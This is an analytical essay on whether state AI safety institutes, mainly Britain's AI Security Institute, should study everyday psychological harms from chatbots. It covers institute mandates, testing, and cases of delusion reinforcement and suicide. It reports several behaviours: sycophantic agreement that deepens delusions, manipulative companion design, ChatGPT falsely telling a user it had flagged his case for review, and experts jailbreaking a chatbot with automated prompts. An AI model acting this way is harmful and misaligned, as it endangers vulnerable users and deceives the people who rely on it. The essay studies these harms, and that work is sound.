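# Should State AI Safety Institutes Take On Everyday Psychological Harms?

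## State AI safety institutes and what it means to widen their remit

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. Around ten governments now run one, under various names, and most set theirs up with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control in mind. Some institutes have since begun to look at everyday psychological harms, which are harms to a person's mental health, judgement or relationships that arise from ordinary use of an AI system. For example, a user who talks to a chatbot every day may come to depend on it emotionally, follow its bad advice, or let it steer their opinions. People disagree about whether these harms belong in a safety institute's work, partly because they mean different things by "belong".

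### How the institutes began

Britain founded the first state AI safety institute. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of three leading AI companies at Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They warned him that the technology was improving ever faster and would have large effects on the state, work and national security. Sunak recalled that the speed had surprised even the people building it. His recollection appears in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report that the Malaysian paper The Star reprinted.

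The UK's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that he would establish the institute, and it launched on 2 November, during a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter sent that day from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, explained that the Taskforce was becoming this more permanent body. The government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, called the institute the world's first and listed the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its partners. The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in 2025. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British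 government, and has roughly 100 staff, many of them from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies.

The United States announced its institute in the same month, and Japan followed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a single type of technical government institution, with a clear mandate related to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. IAPS, the think tank that published the study, adds that none of the three has "catch-all" responsibility for AI in its country. A complaint about a biased hiring tool, for instance, would normally go to another authority.

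Institutes elsewhere take different forms. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the American institute sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standard-setting agency, while Singapore gave the job to an existing university research centre. The European Union's AI Office does the work of a safety institute but also has legal powers to regulate under the EU's AI Act. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) covers an international network whose first meeting was due to bring technical experts from nine countries and the EU to San Francisco in November 2024. The British institute has £360 million in government funding, according to The Star, while its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million in 2026. Most of what follows concerns the British institute, which is the largest and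 has published the most about how it works.

### What an institute does in practice

In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) says the AI Security Institute's primary role is to test new AI models before and after their release. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives a simple example. Staff and colleagues elsewhere in government wrote a set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, some openly harmful and some with a possible innocent use. They expanded the set by rewording and repeating the requests, ran it on various models, and had another language model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. If a high proportion of answers give substantial help, the developer's training of the model to refuse has not worked well. The institute acknowledges that this method covers only text and single questions without follow-up,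 which is a serious limit for studying how a long relationship with a chatbot affects a person.

Other tests need human testers. In the spring of 2026 reporters watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but eventually complied after the experts used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. Staff report such failures to the company concerned, which tries to fix them. In cybersecurity, specialists probe a model by hand to find the upper limit of its abilities, because automated testing tends to miss it. The institute also plans studies that compare what unskilled people can do with an AI model and with an internet search alone.

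Besides testing, the institute does research, which it sorts into six areas of risk. Four concern cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime and autonomous systems. The fifth, "societal resilience", covers risks that emerge as AI spreads through economic and social life, and the sixth, "human influence", covers the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people. Everyday psychological harm, so far as the institute studies it, falls mostly under these last two. A 2025 study from this side of the institute found that chatbots can swing people's political opinions. The institute also gives grants to outside researchers.

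The institute also advises ministers. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. He drew on conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies, and asked the institute to publish the letter in which it had briefed him (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute had advised that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Jade Leung became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, and the same Cabinet Office announcement (2026) named her security advisor to the government's AI Taskforce. The institute is also working with the National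 Cyber Security Centre on how the state should respond when AI agents cause a serious incident (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

### Access by consent

No British law obliges a company to let the institute test anything. Ministers wrote in its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. That is still the position. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten critical gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee's MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree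 about safety.

Companies have cooperated a good deal. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing. But the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models, and the arrangement has faltered more than once. Computer Weekly reported that a committee of MPs was worried in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some models before release, although companies had agreed to this at Bletchley Park. In the autumn of 2026, early access was in doubt for 17 days. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier government plan that would have given the institute a basis in law, though with the aim of strengthening its voluntary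 role. When the MPs' report came out in November 2026, Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

### Four meanings of "within the remit"

Strictly, a public body's remit is the set of matters it is authorised to work on, but people arguing about AI safety institutes use the term more loosely. Widening an institute's remit to cover a harm can mean that the institute studies the harm, funds others to study it, gives it priority in staffing and model testing, or sets or enforces rules about it. The question of remit would arise, for example, if someone at an institute proposed testing whether a chatbot model due for release encourages emotional dependence, in which a user relies on an AI system for emotional needs, finds that reliance hard to reduce, and has their life impaired by it.

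Studying dependence would take a few researchers with a background in psychology and some way of measuring it. They could adapt the crime test, writing conversations in which a lonely user mentions, say, having cancelled dinner with friends in order to keep chatting, and grading how often the model welcomes the news. Since dependence builds up over weeks, they would probably also want a randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance so that differences in outcome can be put down to the condition. Some volunteers would use the model for a month and others would not, and the researchers would track their mood, their contact with friends and how hard they found it to stop. Very little of this depends on a company's goodwill, because the researchers can wait for the release and use the product like anybody else. (Records of how real customers use the model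 are another matter; only the company has those.)

If the institute paid a university to run the trial, its own staff would only have to write a call for proposals, judge the applications and read the results. Nobody who tests whether models can help make bioweapons would have to change jobs. But an outside team would not normally get early access to the model, and the company might well have replaced it by the time the team had results.

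Giving dependence priority is much more demanding because it uses the institute's scarcest resources, skilled engineers and time with a model before release. The test would join the standard set for every major model, and managers would have to decide what to drop when time ran short. The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. That timetable allows for scripted conversations but not a month-long trial, so the priority test would be the cruder version. The company would also have to agree, and a developer that welcomes free help finding security holes may be less happy for a state body to judge how dependent users become on its product. The institute's criteria for choosing work include how severe and widespread a harm is, whether it threatens national security, how far the most advanced capabilities make it worse, and whether a government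 body is best placed to work on solutions. A harm could fall short on several of these and still merit a small study.

Rules would require someone to decide how much encouragement of dependence is too much. The institute could propose a voluntary standard without new powers. It already does this kind of work in other areas and is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. It would need an act of Parliament to make a company submit to the dependence test or hold back a model that failed it, and it would then no longer be the type of safety institute that Araujo and colleagues described.

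Two people can therefore disagree about the remit even though they agree on what the institute should do and might approve the same budget. For example, one may say the institute must take dependence seriously, meaning that it should fund three psychologists and a grant scheme, while the other says it must stay out of the subject, meaning that it shouldn't move engineers off the bioweapons team.

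Published proposals show the same ambiguity, although none of those discussed here is about emotional dependence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want a political decision to widen the institute's mandate so that it can support the growing industry of firms that check AI systems, but they also warn it against becoming a research funder. Whether they favour a wider remit therefore depends on which activity is meant. The research group in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* wants a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene over harms. One could support that and still want the institute to remain a purely scientific body. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the minister for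 AI, spoke of protecting people from "new social harms" and gave bans as his examples, including a social media ban for under-16s. He said he was working on such harms with another cabinet minister, Lisa Nandy, and separately praised the institute for its technical understanding of AI systems. He treated rule-making as a job for ministers but did not say whether the institute should supply the evidence for the rules.

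### Three positions in outline

Supporters of the broad view think that everyday psychological harms matter in their own right, and that a body responsible for the safety of advanced AI should work on them alongside weapons and cyberattacks. They can cite the British institute's founding document, in which ministers named psychological impacts among the likely subjects of early tests. They would want the institute to run the dependence test itself, and many would want it to test every major model.

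On the narrow view, an institute should work only on catastrophic risk and closely related threats to national security. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or gravely harms very many people or removes human control of AI. Someone who holds this view can still think dependence on AI is a serious problem, but would leave testing for it to a health body, a consumer regulator or a university.

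Others think everyday harms matter to an institute mainly as a test bed, where researchers can measure something now to learn about a larger or later version of it. A chatbot that makes users reluctant to leave may offer early evidence of how a more capable system could influence voters, officials or the staff who oversee it. On this view, the institute should run the dependence test as long as it yields this kind of evidence, and leave protecting individual users to others.

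## Which psychological harms are at issue, and whether they count as safety

People who argue about an institute's remit regularly raise five everyday harms: emotional dependence, manipulation, the reinforcement of delusions, poor responses to mental-health crises, and the loss of skill or judgement through over-reliance. These harms often occur together, but they arise in different ways, so a test for one can miss the others. For example, scripted conversations about suicide can show a lot about how a model handles a crisis, but they don't show whether its users can still write a letter without it.

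### How the harms arise

Dependence usually starts when someone who is lonely or anxious talks to a chatbot, which is always available and rarely disagrees, and feels better, so they come back. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technological folie à deux* that the attraction is especially strong for socially anxious people, because a chatbot can't reject them and has no needs of its own to negotiate. But users get no practice at dealing with people while they talk to a chatbot, and may come to find people harder work than before. The harm begins when the user can't cut back and their life suffers. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, use the stronger word "addiction" to mean repeatedly failing to control a behaviour and continuing it despite significant negative consequences. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals yet lists addiction to generative AI.

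Part of the harm comes from how AI companions are designed, though the user's loneliness often has nothing to do with AI. An AI companion is designed to form a continuing personal relationship with its user, and its maker may earn more the longer the user stays. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. A companion also never moves away or dies, so the relationship has no natural end, and some users of the companion app Replika describe feeling guilty about "abandoning" theirs. The paper offers these causal links between design and harm as hypotheses for others to test.

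Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it. Persuasion is broader and includes fair argument. An app that tells a user the annual plan is cheaper is persuading them, while one whose character says it will be heartbroken if they cancel is exploiting their affection. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) describes how manipulation usually happens. A system infers what a user responds to from their clicks, their approvals and the tone of their messages, and the company uses this to sell them things or keep them on the platform. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model trained to win users' approval may learn to play on their guilt. The fault then lies in the training target, and the person affected may feel well.

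A model can fail a user in a mental-health crisis with a single reply. When a user writes that they want to die, the model should recognise what they mean, withhold anything that would help them do it, and steer them towards a person who can help. Instead it may miss a hint, treat the message as fiction, or agree that things are hopeless. This is mainly a fault in the model's behaviour and the developer's testing, even if the crisis began outside the conversation. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) classes such failures as "single-turn" harms, which content moderation mostly covers, and contrasts them with harms that build up over many exchanges, none of which looks wrong alone. Many crises don't fit neatly into the single-turn class. Despair can emerge over weeks, and Dohnány and colleagues think that filters built to catch overt suicidal statements are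 poor at detecting the early signs.

Someone who hands tasks such as drafting or debugging to an assistant does them less often and gradually gets worse at them, even if none of the assistant's replies are bad. Chalkidis and Søgaard separate over-reliance, which is delegating too much at the expense of one's own abilities, from overconfidence, which is trusting the system beyond what it can do. Each can worsen the other, since someone who no longer does the work is less likely to notice mistakes that would have reduced their trust. Delegation is not always harmful. For example, adults who already know arithmetic lose little by using a calculator. Novices may be worse off, because they might never learn the skill.

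Assistants encourage this by giving a complete answer straight away. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest training them to ask questions back, and in a small demonstration they got a chatbot to do so when a user wanted a recipe. But employers and teachers are responsible too. A firm that doubles its staff's workload because they have AI leaves them no time to practise.

### The feedback loop behind delusions

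Dohnány and colleagues explain the reinforcement of delusions as a loop between chatbot and user. Their account begins with training, in which developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. People tend to prefer answers that confirm their beliefs, so the model learns sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The model also adapts to each user, because it generates every reply from the whole conversation so far.

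Suppose a man mentions that his colleagues went to lunch without him and asks whether they meant to leave him out. The chatbot replies that his suspicion is understandable and offers some reasons why they might have. He takes this as confirmation from an intelligent outsider, although the chatbot has no information except what he typed. In his next message he sounds more certain and mentions other slights. The chatbot uses that message to generate its next reply, which supports his suspicion more strongly. Meanwhile, he feels that the chatbot understands him, and he spends less time with people who might suggest that somebody forgot to ask him. Dohnány and colleagues liken the outcome to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other, though they don't claim that the chatbot believes anything.

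They tested the idea in a simulation that opened with a similar complaint about lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The researchers ran 300 conversations of ten turns each and had a separate copy of the model rate the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Each side's score predicted the other's next score, with a coefficient of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot, after allowing for how far each side's paranoia persisted from one message to the next.

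So the loop can run between two language models, at least when some of them have instructions to encourage paranoia. That is weak evidence about people, who stop chatting when they get bored or tired and can talk to friends. Dohnány and colleagues accept that much of their proposal is speculative and that nobody knows how common the loop is. But two of them have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics, which gives the proposal some clinical grounds.

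On this account, neither the chatbot nor the user is solely at fault. Most people could receive the same agreeable reply without harm. But people with psychosis often form confident beliefs on very little evidence and may badly need someone to disagree with them. A developer can't choose its users' state of mind, but it can make a model less sycophantic and test it in long conversations. Single-question tests like the British institute's crime test would miss the loop. Two of the paper's nine authors work at the institute, and others at Microsoft AI and Google DeepMind.

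### Three hard cases

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and that August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to their complaint, he began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. They allege that it gave him information about methods of suicide, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt, and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI denied in court that it had caused his death. It argued that he had violated its terms of use by bypassing safeguards, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

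If the parents' allegations are true, ChatGPT failed Raine in a crisis and may also have deepened his dependence on it by keeping him from his family. OpenAI's defence bears more on who caused the death than on how to classify the harm, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer the next time. A testing body needs to know only whether the model gives dangerous replies to messages like his, and it can find that out without waiting for a court to establish what caused his death. The test conversations would have to be long, because OpenAI acknowledged when the parents sued that its safeguards could become less reliable as an exchange went on.

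Many other plaintiffs also blame the product. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian, survived his experience with ChatGPT and reported it himself. For nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that the world's fate was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts of more than a million words with Brooks's permission and discussed them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). ChatGPT also encouraged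 Brooks to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency.

This is a clear case of a chatbot reinforcing delusions, and the exchange was certainly long enough for a feedback loop. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people already vulnerable to mental illness, and subtler effects in everyone else. But press reports said Brooks had no history of mental illness, and the effect on him was not subtle. Either "vulnerable" has to include people no doctor would have identified beforehand, or the chatbot's behaviour matters more, relative to the user's condition, than the theory suggests. By contrast, the plaintiff in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* already had a diagnosis. He alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them because it lacked safeguards. OpenAI responded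 that its models encourage users to seek help in the real world, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026).

The events that followed Brooks's recovery are harder to classify. He asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it said it had flagged the matter for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. The false assurance might be called manipulation, because it led a distressed man to think help was coming, but chatbots often make things up about their own abilities, and nothing in Adler's account suggests that the falsehood served any purpose. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. That was a failure by the company's staff and procedures, which testing the model before release would not have revealed.

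In the third case, which is imaginary, a retired woman chats with an AI companion for an hour every evening. She sees her friends, sleeps well and skips the chat when her grandchildren visit. She would be upset if the company closed the service, as people are when a favourite café closes, but she isn't emotionally dependent in the sense used here, because she can easily cut back and nothing in her life has suffered.

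Knox and colleagues would ask whether she is worse off overall than she would be with either no companion or a more responsibly designed one. She is probably better off than she would be with no companion. It is unclear whether a different design would suit her better, although they don't count a mere failure to benefit someone as harm. Ifländer and colleagues are more suspicious of her contentment. They count damage to a person's emotional life as harm "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual", and they worry that a system can change what someone cares about so gradually that she no longer notices what she has lost. They also count harm to other people, such as a daughter who now gets fewer calls.

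They have a point, since people who drift away from their friends are not always the first to notice. But to act on this definition, an institute would need some outward sign, such as fewer friendships or an inability to stop. Without one, it would have to treat happiness itself as a symptom. A survey that counted this woman as a victim because she uses the product every day would exaggerate the problem.

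### Whether these harms count as safety

Engineers consider a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines a harm's likelihood and severity. Fearnley and colleagues observe that engineers have traditionally counted only physical harm to people, property and the environment. They propose adding psychological harm, defined broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress. The threshold is deliberately low, so even frustration with a chatbot counts as a harm, but an annoying product can still be safe if the risk is acceptable. As precedent, they cite social media regulation, particularly Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological".

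Fearnley and colleagues would assign systemic harms, such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy, to the wider field of AI ethics rather than to safety. Politics, culture and the economy influence these harms over long periods, so engineers have no workable method for estimating how much risk a given system adds. By contrast, an engineer can diagram the possible causes and consequences of an abusive chatbot reply, with the safeguards in between. Fearnley and colleagues also fear that "safety" would lose its meaning if it covered everything undesirable about AI.

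Their definition fits delusions and crises well but fits loss of skill poorly. They list "cognitive atrophy" among the harms that an assessment might cover, yet someone who has forgotten how to do something may feel no distress. The definition also leaves out manipulation that keeps its target cheerful. Their practical objection may not apply only to systemic harms. Emotional dependence is hard to trace to a product for much the same reasons, since it develops over months and is bound up with a person's family, work and health.

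In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, two of the same researchers, Fearnley and Habli (2025), later described how the meaning of safety has changed, rather than what it ought to be. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. In the 1970s "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word has since crept vertically, to milder behaviour such as one-off or unintended acts, and horizontally, to new settings such as offices and the internet. According to Fearnley and Habli, safety in AI has also crept vertically, to mood and general wellbeing, and horizontally, to systemic injustice and human extinction.

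People who want institutes to work only on catastrophes cannot rule out psychological harm just by appealing to what safety originally meant, because human extinction caused by AI is as recent an addition to the engineering meaning as loneliness caused by AI. The traditional meaning, as Fearnley and Habli describe it, also already included severe psychological injury such as trauma. A delusion that ends in a suicide attempt would probably always have counted as a safety issue, whereas feeling low after an evening on a companion app is the sort of harm that the word has only recently come to include.

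Fearnley and Habli don't judge whether the change is progress. It may push developers to state exactly which harms they have considered when they argue that a system is safe enough to release. It has also led researchers to argue over whose concerns are real. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to the field of AI safety. They reject two narrower definitions, one that confines the field to catastrophic risks from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of engineering. Their first reason is that the narrower definitions separate work that belongs together. Hate speech and bomb instructions both result from what was in a model's training data, and many techniques for controlling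 models apply to harms of any size. Their second, practical reason is that a research community that ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent should prevent more harm than one that excludes some projects from the start.

One worry about this proposal is that work on catastrophes would lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect that it does not. Their reply assumes that people can compare the two kinds of work reasonably well. Researchers can at least try to measure whether a change to a chatbot reduces dependence, but they have no comparable way to measure how much a project has lowered the chance of human extinction. The choice of definition might not settle the priorities, because a committee told to judge every proposal on its merits might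 favour whatever it could measure or be swayed by the size of the worst case.

Definitions may still influence what researchers notice. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the documentation of seven leading model families, and the titles and abstracts of papers at the main AI conferences, for words related to various risks. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. The search found no papers on deskilling and only two on addiction. They suggest several reasons for this. Regulation obliges companies to deal with other risks first, and firms have little commercial incentive to make people use their products less. These harms are also hard to spot in any single output, which deters researchers who need quick results, and academics tend to follow the industry's lead.

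They offer these explanations as their own impressions. Their count is also limited because a keyword search misses papers that use other words, and psychologists and doctors don't normally publish at AI conferences. Much of the evidence they cite on deskilling, including a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, comes from other fields. The search therefore shows neglect by companies and AI engineers, but it doesn't show neglect by science as a whole, and it didn't cover state institutes.

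### From a safety matter to an institute's job

Even the widest definition of safety does not determine what an institute should do. Food contamination is a safety matter, but nobody expects the nuclear inspectorate to deal with it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are writing about a research field, which has thousands of members who can work on many harms at once. Reducing harm from AI may be reason enough for a research field to take on a project, but a small institute also has to ask whether someone else is better placed to do the work.

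The answer can differ from one harm to another. Bad replies in a crisis and growing agreement with a delusion are model behaviors, so testers with early access can look for them before release. Deskilling shows up in a workforce or a school after months of use, so a week's early access would hardly help testers study it. Dependence falls in between, because scripted conversations can test the model's side of it but not the user's. A consumer regulator would know more than a machine-learning engineer about the replies Brooks got from customer support.

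An institute's job can include harms that aren't safety matters in the engineer's sense. Fearnley and colleagues exclude damage to democracy because their methods can't assess it, but a government could still ask its institute to study how chatbots influence voters, and the British institute already does this. Ministers decide what an institute may work on, so they can include or exclude psychological harm without first agreeing on what safety means.

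## What the institutes' mandates include and leave out

British ministers have never defined the AI Security Institute's remit in law. Instead, a founding paper from 2023, a press release and a letter from 2025, the institute's research agenda, and later ministerial statements describe what it covers. None of these rules out work on psychological harm. The founding paper and the agenda both provide for some of it, but since 2025 ministers have concentrated on security and said little about psychological harm.

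### Britain changes the name

In 2023 the UK government told its AI safety institute to concentrate on "the most advanced current AI capabilities and any future developments", and added that "Both AI safety and security are in scope". This limited the kind of AI system the institute would study more than the kind of harm. Ministers had listed the psychological impacts of the newest chatbots for early tests, but a companion app running on a small, dated model would have been a poor fit, however much distress it caused.

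Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, explained the change by citing chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The press release said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

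Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's remark is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which paired safety with security. But Kyle may have been roughly right about the work. He announced a new team but no closures, and another part of his department already handled the subjects he ruled out.

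He gave that reason ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) described the institute's concern as "serious AI risks with security implications". He said his department was dealing with bias through a funding competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. He closed with the possibility that AI models themselves, and not just the people who misuse them, might become dangerous. The letter does not mention psychological harm, wellbeing or dependence.

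Either side can use this silence. Those who want the institute to study dependence can point out that Kyle named the subjects he was excluding and dependence was not among them, while opponents can reply that his list was open-ended. The press release ruled out bias and freedom of speech, but Kyle wrote in his letter of "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which might include emotional dependence. Dependence also has few obvious "security implications".

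I think most lawyers would say the first reading is stronger, but the letter wasn't drafted as a statute, so its wording shouldn't be given that much weight.

 

The research agenda the institute published under its new name is better evidence of what its mandate allows. The agenda includes emotional bonds with chatbots and the effects of AI advice on wellbeing, and the institute still lists both. Kyle's wording also concerned the institute's priorities, and he did not say that it was barred from studying anything else.

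### What the research agenda allows

The AI Security Institute's criteria are whether a risk could cause "severe and widespread harm or pose threats to national security", whether the most advanced AI makes that risk especially worse, and whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to provide solutions.

A few paragraphs later, the institute introduces its six areas of risk with almost the same phrase, but with "and" in place of "or". With "or", a severe and widespread psychological harm qualifies even if no enemy could exploit it, but with "and" it must also threaten national security, which would exclude most harms that arise when a lonely person talks to a chatbot.

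The institute's choices fit the "or" wording much better than the "and" wording. It tests whether models will help with embezzlement, which is a crime but rarely a threat to the nation. It also plans to study over-reliance on AI and changes in the labour market. Much of its agenda would fall outside the mandate if "and" were the real rule, so the "and" version is probably loose drafting.

In the area called human influence, the institute's stated worry is that AI systems may gain the ability to manipulate people or subtly steer them as people delegate more decisions. This could erode individual autonomy and, at scale, cause social instability. The institute divides the area into three vulnerabilities:

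- overt persuasion, deception and manipulation, which are deliberate attempts to influence someone
- para-social relationships, which are one-sided emotional bonds with an AI system or virtual character
- imperceptible influence, in which a system steers people for commercial or political ends without their noticing

The second item comes closest to emotional dependence, but the institute's stated concern is that such bonds leave users open to "social or emotional manipulation". A man who neglects his family for a chatbot that never tries to influence him would be dependent, but his case would fall outside that concern.

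The same is true of the planned research on "relationship-seeking" models, which try to form a bond with the user. The institute wants to know whether long interactions with them could lead to manipulation of people's preferences or behaviour. It gives similar reasons for another study in this area, based on a game in which a detective questions another player by chat to work out whether that player is lying about their gender. A chatbot can take either role. The institute justifies the study partly by calling such behaviours "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". It also wants to use what it learns about influence to understand how attackers might trick staff into letting them into computer systems.

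One planned study has no such justification. The institute intends to evaluate whether advice from AI models on health, relationships or careers improves or harms users' wellbeing. The study would measure harm to users whether or not anyone was manipulated. This is the clearest sign in the British texts that the institute's remit includes ordinary psychological harm for its own sake.

Societal resilience, the other area relevant to psychological harm, was new in 2025. The institute lists "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" among the risks it may model, along with harm to health from unreliable answers. It gives special attention to AI that people encounter in ways they may be unable to control or consent to. This applies more clearly to a patient whose hospital uses AI than to someone who downloads a companion app, although consent is less straightforward once the app's user finds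 it hard to stop.

Of the five harms people usually raise, the agenda explicitly includes manipulation and over-reliance, and it addresses dependence indirectly, through para-social relationships. It does not mention the reinforcement of delusions or poor replies in a mental-health crisis. Harm to health from unreliable answers could cover both, though agreeing with a delusion is a different kind of failure from getting a drug dose wrong. The institute describes its lists as samples and says its areas may change as it hears about the severity and prevalence of new risks.

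### The word "diffuse"

In December 2025 the institute published a report on trends in frontier AI. The BBC reported on 18 December that the report left out short-term unemployment and the environmental impact of computing. The institute said it focuses on social effects closely linked to what AI systems can do, rather than more "diffuse" economic or environmental effects.

Many everyday psychological harms are also diffuse, in that they are spread thinly over many people and no single event reveals their size. Avoiding everything diffuse would rule out most of them, but the same report covered people's use of AI for emotional support, so the institute evidently did not exclude every diffuse harm. It seems to distinguish harms by how directly they follow from a model's abilities. People become attached to a chatbot because it is good at conversation, whereas the electricity it uses would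 matter just as much if it were bad at conversation.

The explanation for the report's omissions does not put those subjects outside the institute's remit. The research agenda lists threats to economic stability from labour market changes, which is close to one of the omitted subjects.

### A new department and a more urgent tone

When Andy Burnham reorganised the government in July 2026, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office together with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Kyle's old department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lost its functions to several others. The institute's website still listed that department as its home on 30 November 2026, but the website is out of date, since the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in September.

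Responsibility for online safety and disinformation moved to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which weakens the reasoning in Kyle's letter. He could leave bias out of the institute's focus because colleagues in the same department, under the same secretary of state, were working on it. Since the reorganisation, the people who test frontier models and the people who make policy on online harm report to different departments. A psychological harm caused by a chatbot could concern both, and either might reasonably assume that the other is dealing with it.

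The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, set out the government's current approach in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors because laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. From this he drew the principle that government must protect the people a new technology harms. Supporters of a wide remit could adopt this principle, since it would cover people harmed by chatbots, but the institute cannot enforce the law as the factory inspectors did.

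In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) promised security measures: stronger cyber defences, a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and a fresh look at a bill on protecting essential services. He described the institute's job as independently testing the capabilities and risks of the most advanced systems. The harms to individuals he mentioned were deepfake fraud and the use of "nudification" tools to humiliate and blackmail people with fake naked images. Humiliation is psychological, but in these cases the harm comes from someone else using AI to attack the victim, not from the victim's own use of a product.

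Student press coverage of the speech had much the same emphasis. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) quoted Narayan's warning that a breach of British cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable". Narayan also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Taken alone, that instruction could cover the risk of dependence, but he gave it in a speech about attacks and autonomous systems.

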